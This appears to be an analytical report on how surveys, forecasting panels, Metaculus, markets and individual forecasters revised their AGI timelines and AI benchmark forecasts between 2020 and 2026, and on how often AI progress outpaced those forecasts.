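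The differences in participation that AI Impacts measured are too small to explain the 2023 revision. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers it contacted and took part at about two thirds of the average rate, so they were roughly 7% of respondents instead of 10%. Even if women put the chance of HLMI by 2047 twenty percentage points lower than men did, correcting the imbalance would change the combined probability by less than one point and move the forecast date by a year or so. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia also took part less often, but they expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for them would make the 2023 date even earlier.

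Other differences are harder to rule out. Researchers who had become excited about AI after ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer a survey about its future, and researchers who publish at the four new venues may hold different views from those who publish at NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts tried to limit the first problem by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. A real shift in opinion is by far the most likely explanation for most of the thirteen-year change, but the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

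In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Zhang's team had also reworded many of the questions (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). Still, the sample gives no sign that researchers were moving their dates earlier in the years just before GPT-3.

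### How old the answers are when people use them

AI Impacts put the 2022 results online on 4 August 2022, when the oldest answers were about two months old. The 2023 answers were about three months old when the preprint came out and two years old when the journal version did. That month, the trade publication PYMNTS ran *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, which said researchers had released the survey "this month", although only the journal article had come out then.

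The same answers were still in use as a measure of expert opinion in November 2026, long after Sarma and colleagues cited them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the risk estimates of 241 AI models with those of 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question 37 months earlier. The researchers answered before any company had released a reasoning model, but many of the AI models came later. If the time horizon doubled every seven months throughout that period, the tasks AI could handle became about forty times as long.

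The newer survey took much longer to appear. On 28 July 2025, AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked an online forum for a more recent survey than those already available. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results "should be out soon". They were still unpublished three months later, when any answers collected in 2024 were at least ten months old. No newer round was public for nearly two years after the 2023 preprint. An annual survey would have kept the newest public answers reasonably fresh if the results had come out as quickly as they did in 2022.

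### Asking the same people twice

LEAP was designed to keep the same respondents from one survey to the next. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project surveys its panel every month and asks for reasons as well as numbers. The experts include computer scientists, economists, technologists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Most waves cover a new subject, such as robotics or security, so the panel does not update every forecast each month.

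In Wave 8 (April and May 2026), LEAP for the first time gathered updates on a question from Wave 1 (summer 2025). Panellists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century"), agriculture at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10 ("epoch"). Each panellist divides 100% probability among the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute computes an expected level from these probabilities.

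| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters cover only the 264 who answered both times, so a change in who took part cannot explain the increase. The experts' rise of 0.20 is equivalent to each expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. Superforecasters moved nearly twice as far, and the public hardly moved. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice for the likeliest level changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

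Most individual forecasts changed little. Of the 264 panellists, about 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. Some of the 29 may have had good reasons, such as disappointment with how slowly companies were adopting AI. But panellists probably don't remember exactly how they spread their probability nine months earlier, and anyone who answers such a question afresh will give a slightly different answer. If chance produces about as many large rises as large falls, most of the large rises were noise too.

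### Was this slow?

A fifth of a level looks like a small revision given how much happened in AI between the two waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a hard programming benchmark soon after panellists had forecast 14% for 2026. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April.

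It may still have been about right. Anyone who expected AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 must already have expected rapid progress in 2025 and 2026, and so had less reason to revise. A panellist who thinks that regulation, cost or the habits of large organisations will decide how much AI changes society by 2040 could also reasonably move very little in response to a stronger programming model. The scale is also coarse, since each level covers an enormous range of effects.

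The superforecasters' answers are better evidence of slowness. In 2025 they were 0.36 of a level below the experts', and nine months later they were 0.17 below. The experts may already have known things in 2025 that the superforecasters took until 2026 to absorb. If so, the superforecasters had been underusing available information, and their forecasts should rise further towards the experts'. But the superforecasters may instead have started with more doubt about AI, in which case the same news would rightly have moved them further. They could also have been copying the experts, whose answers LEAP had published by then.

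Nordhaus's test needs at least two revisions per person, and LEAP's two waves give only one. A third wave would therefore help distinguish these explanations, provided the institute compares individual forecasts as well as group averages.

### When a share of votes becomes a probability

A critic also disputed what one of LEAP's questions had measured. LEAP's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The critic replied that LEAP had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario most closely matched reality, not how likely each scenario was.

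The two can differ widely. A panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 23%, while giving that scenario no chance of winning the vote. A panellist who sees a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that the whole panel votes for the scenario, and who otherwise expects it to get no votes, should also answer 23%. Even if the scenario won the vote, it might not have come true in full, since panellists only have to find it closer to what happened than the alternatives.

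The critic was right, and the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A predicted vote share can still be useful for studying updating, because the 2030 vote will produce a number, such as 35%, and a forecaster's error can be measured more precisely against that than against a yes or no. But anyone who took the original post's 23% as a probability and compared it with a real probability from a later survey would mistake a difference in wording for a change of mind.

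In Wave 8, panellists answered a similar pair of questions about AGI. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens and, assuming it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall 50% date is later than 2050, at roughly 2057, because the conditional forecast has to reach 62.5% before the overall probability reaches 50% (80% × 62.5% = 50%).

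Both dates are later than the 2047 from the 2023 survey, but this doesn't show that experts have pushed back their AGI forecasts despite three years of fast progress. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to reach than HLMI. But its panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI authors, and a majority of the panel may take years to agree that AGI has arrived.

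## How quickly do public forecasts and markets react to AI releases?

Metaculus forecasters have at times moved their predicted date for AGI by many years within a few months, long before any survey showed a change. At other times they have been slow to update. In 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, their median date was no earlier than it had been before the announcement. It then moved more than two years earlier in under eight weeks. Market prices can react within minutes on questions that will soon be settled, but they may hardly react on distant ones.

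### What the two Metaculus questions require

Most of the public record comes from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened in January 2020, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened that August. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the criteria. "Weak" AGI requires a single system that can do things such as solve the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. General AI requires a system that can survive two hours of questioning by judges trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car from instructions, and show expertise in many fields.

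These criteria limit what we can infer from a revision. Forecasters may keep the same date for general AI after a model transforms programming if they think robotics will be the last requirement to be met. Someone also has to run the tests, and AI companies have little commercial reason to check whether their newest model can finish a game from 1984. If forecasters expect a system to be capable in 2027 but think nobody will check until 2028, they should answer 2028. Faster AI progress would then bring the date forward only if someone also ran the tests sooner.

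### The forecasts from 2020 to 2026

The medians below come from saved copies of the questions and from people who quoted them at the time. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* recorded the medians a month before ChatGPT's release. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, compared those from the start and end of 2025. Longterm Wiki saved a copy in March 2026, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted the median in September.

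| When | Weak AGI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2050 | about 2070 | The Decoder; Sarma and colleagues |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Around the start of 2025 | December 2026 | July 2031 | Metaculus; Wiblin |
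| About February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus; Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 4 September 2026 | – | February 2033 | AI Futures Project |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
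| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The largest drop in Metaculus timelines came before ChatGPT. Between spring and October 2022, the median date moved about fourteen years earlier for weak AGI and about seventeen years earlier for general AI. The releases of Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 that April may have prompted some of this. With the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median moved only about two more years earlier for weak AGI and about nine for general AI. AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in the summer of 2022 still put HLMI at 2060, so Metaculus forecasters made their largest revision about a year before a similar one appeared in the surveys.

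Some of the movement in 2022 was probably noise. The median forecast for general AI went from June 2036 at one point in July to July 2043 in September, and no obvious setback that summer would justify adding seven years.

### How much of the change is just the calendar

In February 2025, forecasters gave general AI (AGI) a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. Nearly a quarter of that probability was on dates that had passed without AGI by early September 2026. A forecaster who had learned nothing else should have ruled out those dates and moved the median to roughly the original 62% point, which falls in about 2033 on a smooth curve through the three figures.

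The actual median in September 2026 was February 2033, so after nineteen months of AI releases, the community's forecast was about where the passage of time alone would have put it. By late October the median was November 2030, more than two years earlier. The expected wait fell from 62 months in February 2025 to 40 months in December 2026, even though the median dates forecast in those two months were within two weeks of each other.

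The same adjustment makes the delay in 2025 look smaller. The median moved three years and seven months later between February 2025 and January 2026. The passage of time alone accounts for one to two years of that, depending on how forecasters had spread their probability over the first year.

Stale forecasts can make AGI look too close as well as too far away, because forecasters don't always remove probability from dates that have passed. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus community gave weak AGI a 25% chance of having arrived by 23 September, more than a month earlier, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may have believed that an existing model already qualified but hadn't been tested. Others probably hadn't looked at their forecasts for a while. If all of the probability on past dates was left over from old forecasts, removing it would move the median about a year later,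 to the second half of 2028.

### The first weeks after a release

The readings in the table are too far apart to show how forecasts changed in the first week after any release, though a researcher could measure this with Metaculus's full history. The table does allow a rough comparison of forecasts' responses to two capability jumps.

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, with benchmark scores well above expectations. From the start of January to February 2025, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved fifteen months earlier. Forecasters may already have reacted in late December, so the full response could have been larger. Within a year, the median was more than two years later than it had been at the start of January 2025.

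The response to Mythos Preview was very different:

| Date | Days after the announcement | Median for general AI | Change since 15 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2026 | 74 | February 2033 | 5 months later |
| 4 September 2026 | 150 | February 2033 | 5 months later |
| 26 October 2026 | 202 | November 2030 | 22 months earlier |
| Early December 2026 | about 240 | April 2030 | 29 months earlier |

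None of the eventual fall had happened two and a half months after Mythos Preview's release, or five months after. Other models came out over the summer and autumn, so the fall was not simply a delayed response to Mythos Preview. But the question received very little attention while that model was news. It had 650 comments on 15 March, 654 on 20 June and 670 on 26 October. Metaculus displayed 1,900 forecasters in both June and October, so an influx of new forecasters can't explain the fall. However, Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a fairly small group of active forecasters could have caused much of it.

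### What named forecasters did

Published forecasts by named individuals avoid the problem of changing respondents. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks thirteen people who have given at least two dated forecasts, including the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, independent forecasters and AI safety researchers. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025, several moved theirs later, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their forecast earlier.

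The forecasters' agreement in the last result is much weaker evidence than thirteen independent observations would be. People who change their minds are more likely to publish a new forecast than people who don't, and these forecasters read the same benchmarks and one another's posts. They also define AGI in different ways, and the tracker rounds their forecasts to four dates, so the directions of the changes are more reliable than their sizes.

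In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He did so even though he thought AI had been improving faster than before. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

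He moved his forecast later because he had taken seriously the possibility of much faster progress. At the start of 2025 he had seen reasonable arguments that larger-scale reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, would produce a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. That didn't happen, and the faster doubling could have been a one-off gain from o3. He now expected the time horizon to double every 170 days, which would take AI to month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, AI would still have to go from month-long benchmark tasks to all of research engineering, and then to the rest of AI research.

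One commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend much on GPT-5, though, because it draws on progress over the whole year. Its weak point turned out to be the 170-day doubling time. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the time horizon had been doubling every four months since mid-2024. At that rate, the doublings that Greenblatt expected to take four years would take less than three.

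Others revised their forecasts for different reasons. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called o3's December results shocking but its rollout slow and underwhelming. Wiblin found that many people had hoped training on mathematics and programming would also make models good at messier work, such as organising an event, but it mostly hadn't. He also argued that more than two thirds of the gains from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. There weren't enough chips to increase thinking time that much again, so he expected slower progress.

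### Was moving later in 2025 a mistake?

In hindsight, the forecasts moved in the wrong direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little. The move may still have been reasonable, depending on what forecasters could have known at the time.

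One argument for slower progress was that AI agents were becoming about as expensive as the people they might replace. Wiblin thought so in January 2026, but largely withdrew the argument after Redwood Research found that the cost of a successful AI run on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost, even as the tasks grew longer. It was fair to give this argument some weight in 2025 and less in 2026.

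Overreaction better explains why some people treated GPT-5 as a sign that AI had stalled. The model was in line with the existing trend. Greenblatt had given real weight to a jump above the trend, and so had reason to expect slower progress after the release, but someone who had expected the trend to continue should not have changed their forecast. The mood in the industry changed much more than the measurements did. Wiblin points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before, and kept rising at that pace while people became more pessimistic.

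That faster trend is also the best evidence of slow updating. Forecasters could not have been sure of it after a few months, because a single improvement such as o3 can look like a faster trend. By the end of 2025 they had more than a year of data, but many changed their minds only after using Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that could finish substantial programming projects alone. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin recorded his explanation of the longer timelines on 29 January 2026, after opinion had begun to turn, and later said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

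Individual forecasters then corrected themselves fairly quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By July, Wiblin's forecast had shifted earlier by about a year. The Metaculus median shifted by a similar amount, becoming fourteen months earlier between January and mid-March. Its standstill from then until September looks slow, unless forecasters were waiting for progress in robotics. The 2025 revisions were probably a mix of fair responses and some overreaction, and the size of each depends on what people had expected beforehand.

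### When a market price can't keep up

Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets often move quickly towards shorter timelines after major model releases, but this depends on people trading. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and its criteria but uses play money, and it has attracted about 23 traders. Its expected date was 2036.04, or mid-January 2036, in April 2025 and still 2036.04 in December, which suggests that hardly anyone had traded in those eight months. Over roughly the same period, the Metaculus median moved later by more than three years. By April 2026 Manifold's date had moved later by four months, while named forecasters were moving their dates earlier. The Manifold and Metaculus dates aren't comparable, because Manifold shows a mean, which a small chance of a very late date can pull far above the median.

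Real-money markets can also update slowly when a contract takes years to settle. Suppose traders can earn an annual return r elsewhere, and a contract with price p pays one dollar in T years if AGI has arrived. Buying is worthwhile only if the true chance is above p(1+r)^T, and betting against AGI only if it is below 1 − (1−p)(1+r)^T. Between those limits, nobody has a reason to hold the contract to settlement, so the price can stay where it is.

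With a price of 30 cents and a return of 5% a year elsewhere:

| Time to settlement | True chances at which the price can stay at 30 cents |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% to 31% |
| 14 years | 0% to 59% |

In the fourteen-year case, even someone who knows that AGI won't arrive would have to pay 70 cents now for a dollar in fourteen years, a return of 2.6% a year. Strong evidence could double the true chance of AGI without giving anybody a good reason to trade. The range of probabilities in which trading isn't worthwhile narrows if the platform pays interest on open positions, or if traders plan to sell early because they expect others to change their minds soon. Sarma and colleagues also note that in a thin market, someone with a large stake in an AI company could cheaply push the price in whichever direction suits them.

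Contracts on dated events avoid most of this. The International Mathematical Olympiad takes place every July, so a trader who spots a wrong price in June has to wait only a few weeks to be paid. The contract's wording still matters. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, with former medallists grading its answers. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score, graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators. For those two days, a contract that required official grading could reasonably trade well below one dollar even if traders fully believed OpenAI. An analyst could mistake that discount for slow updating when it reflected doubt about whether the result met the contract's rules.

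### Bonds, shares and chips

Financial markets have far more money and attention than any prediction market, but their prices depend on much besides AI. In standard economic theory, people who expect to be much richer soon, or who expect a catastrophe, have less reason to save, so bond yields should rise. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around model releases, which doesn't look like investors gradually coming to expect AGI. Investors may have understood each release at once and still thought AGI was unlikely, in which case yields would not rise with more time.

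Share prices respond more directly, although not always at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia did not collapse in the next four days of trading, but fell by about 17% on 27 January. Investors seem to have needed time to agree on what the model meant. The fall reflected their worries about Nvidia's profits, so it does not directly measure how soon they expected AGI. A way to build strong AI with fewer chips could be bad news for a chipmaker and also bring AGI closer.

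Chip rental prices gave a clearer signal in 2026. Computing power had been getting about 30% cheaper each year for a decade. After AI agents took off in December 2025, the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% in about seven months, according to Wiblin. Customers were paying for work they wanted done that week, so the price could rise without anyone forming a view about AGI. Over the same months, the Metaculus date for general AI moved only from November to February 2033.

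## How often has AI progress overtaken published forecasts?

A forecast of next year's best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) can be checked soon, unlike a forecast that AGI will arrive in the 2040s. In three contests that began in 2021, 2022 and late 2024, forecasters answered 13 questions about AI's test results. AI did clearly better than the typical forecast on nine of them, about as well as forecast on two, and worse on two. AI has also overtaken several forecasts for 2026 and 2030. These are weaker evidence, because before its deadline a forecast of a record score can be proved too low but not too high.

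### Two early contests

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They forecast the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

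| Benchmark | Subject | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | mathematics contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | video recognition | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% in a year and 50% only in about 2025, but it reached 50.3% within the year. The size of this miss depends heavily on the date the forecasts came due, because the 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model whose results appeared that same day. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high.

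The forecasters' probabilities were worse than their central guess, because they gave almost no chance to a score near 50%. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, to forecast MATH scores for 2026 without that limit, and they gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50% even by then. A reader of his post pointed out that scores on another language benchmark had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Few people had tried MATH by mid-2021, so the forecasters had good reason to allow for a similar jump. Their mistake looks more like a poor starting estimate than a slow response to news.

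Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reported that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus community did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was again far outside their range. Sarma and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. The first year supports that claim much better than the second, when the best forecasts showed no obvious bias in either direction.

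These figures also depend on the contest rules. The MATH question did not allow calculators, so Steinhardt's result excludes a version of GPT-4 that could run code and scored 84.3% within weeks of the deadline.

In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader forecasting tournament from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's site found no overall bias, but only because forecasters' underestimates of progress on benchmarks offset their overestimates of growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Some of the overestimates are weak evidence about AI progress, since one set of questions mostly concerned supercomputers that run physical simulations, and paper counts depend on conference deadlines.

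The forecasts weren't very good. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical questions and zero for a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the possible range. An earlier study of 64 AI questions, from 2021, found weak signs that Metaculus forecasters expected too *much* progress, so the bias was not always towards caution.

### The 2022 tournament

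In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. They forecast between June and October 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. Its post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred:

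| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the results could only happen together, the chance would be 2.3%. The second figure is more realistic because all four results came from better language models, so it's fairest to treat the table as one large surprise rather than four independent ones.

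The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Although the experts did better on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

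Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, but a no-change rule would have been very inaccurate on the MATH benchmark. The result supports comparing every AI forecast with a plain extrapolation and asking forecasters who depart from it to explain why.

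### Forecasts for 2026 and 2030 that came true early

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, but AI progress has already overtaken several of them. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), whereas the median expert had forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

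That 33% is GPT-5.2's score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. There were only fifteen, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than all four combined. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. Todd, who is on the panel, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, perhaps from another problem set or model. The expert forecast for 2026 was too low on either figure, because the question counts the highest score, but the size of the gap between forecast and ability is much less certain.

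On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The benchmark changed in between. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In the main set, Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 of 300 problems and removed five. Todd's figure for 2025 is a score on the first version, and his figure for September 2026 is almost certainly a score on the second. If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system could have scored only 57% on the first version. Many of the errors were probably less serious, but part of the rise from 40% to 94% came from fixing the test. The forecast for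 2026 was still too low, since AI had passed 32% on the uncorrected version.

The largest miss was in research mathematics. Between August and September 2025, 277 experts on LEAP forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd notes that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had expected a result of this kind in about 2054. His own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

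A single 10% forecast is weak evidence, and LEAP's experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving at least a 50% chance by 2030. Those who gave high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to solving a problem. Sceptics argued that Millennium problems need new ideas, whereas Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques. Some low forecasts also reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award. A panellist who thought the question required an award would have put the chance for 2027 near zero however good AI became.

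Metaculus forecasters had been moving their dates later on a stricter version of this question. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement. The probability of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%. If forecasters had spread that 39% evenly over the five years, seventeen months without a solution would have reduced it to about 32%, so they also became somewhat more sceptical. But only 17 people had forecast by then, and one or two of them could have caused the change.

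LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to diagnose. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3 hours. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

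A rise in the time horizon from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025. At the four-month pace seen since mid-2024, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he considered that on track. METR had also replaced its original set of tasks before the survey, and Kokotajlo and colleagues observed that the trend is faster on the new version. That change alone would have made a panellist who used the old doubling time forecast too low.

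The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to explain. They gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour time horizon by 2030, although even the old seven-month pace would reach that in about September 2027. They may have expected progress to slow sharply, or METR to run out of tasks long enough to measure it.

Todd's scorecard of October 2026 covers many of these forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less. Panellists expected generative AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July. Some forecasts have held up, including those of little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

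Todd calls AI company leaders only a little too optimistic, but his rule of thumb allows up to eighteen months for things they promised in six. He also chose which forecasts to include, and many of their deadlines haven't arrived, so his scorecard probably contains a larger share of forecasts that were too slow than a complete count would.

### A survey that came close

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey with fixed deadlines at the end of 2025, so forecasts could miss in both directions. Its 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI published the results in an analysis with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

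| Benchmark | Subject | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software repairs | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | cybersecurity | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | computer use | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | hard mathematics | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

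Two of these results have caveats. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting score and result come from rather different tests.

Respondents' uncertainty was also about right. Roughly a third of them gave ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, and on average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges did. The share was lowest on Cybench, at 70%. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny, which had little to do with what models could do.

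This group probably came so much closer than the people in the 2022 tournament because their forecasts covered only one year and many of them had newer information. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of 413 ranked forecasters, or two thirds, answered after OpenAI announced o3. The ranks it gives for the project's own staff imply that these later forecasters took 33 of the top 41 places, or about four fifths. Expecting early HLMI was not enough by itself, because respondents who expected it after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance.

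Forecasters who answered after o3 also seem to have overreacted to it on FrontierMath. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so forecasts rose by about a third more than the outcome warranted. But different people answered before and after, so this doesn't measure how individuals changed their minds. Epoch AI's own tests decided the question, and the best score in them, 18.7%, was lower than OpenAI's figure for o3. Errors in the first version of FrontierMath may also have lowered the final score. Respondents could therefore have been right about how good AI would become at mathematics and still have forecast too high a score.

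Results were mixed on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for their ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Someone who had answered 50% to each of these questions would have scored almost the same as the respondents. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. AI companies' revenue was nearly double the median forecast.

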